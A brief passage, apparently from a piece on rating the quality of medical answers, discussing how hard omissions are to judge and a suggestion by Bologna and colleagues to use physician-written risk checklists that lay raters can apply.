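Omissions are probably the hardest item for anyone to judge, including physicians. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying risk checklists. A physician would write one list for each type of question, and a lay rater could then check many of the items, as long as their wording doesn't depend on terms she would misread.
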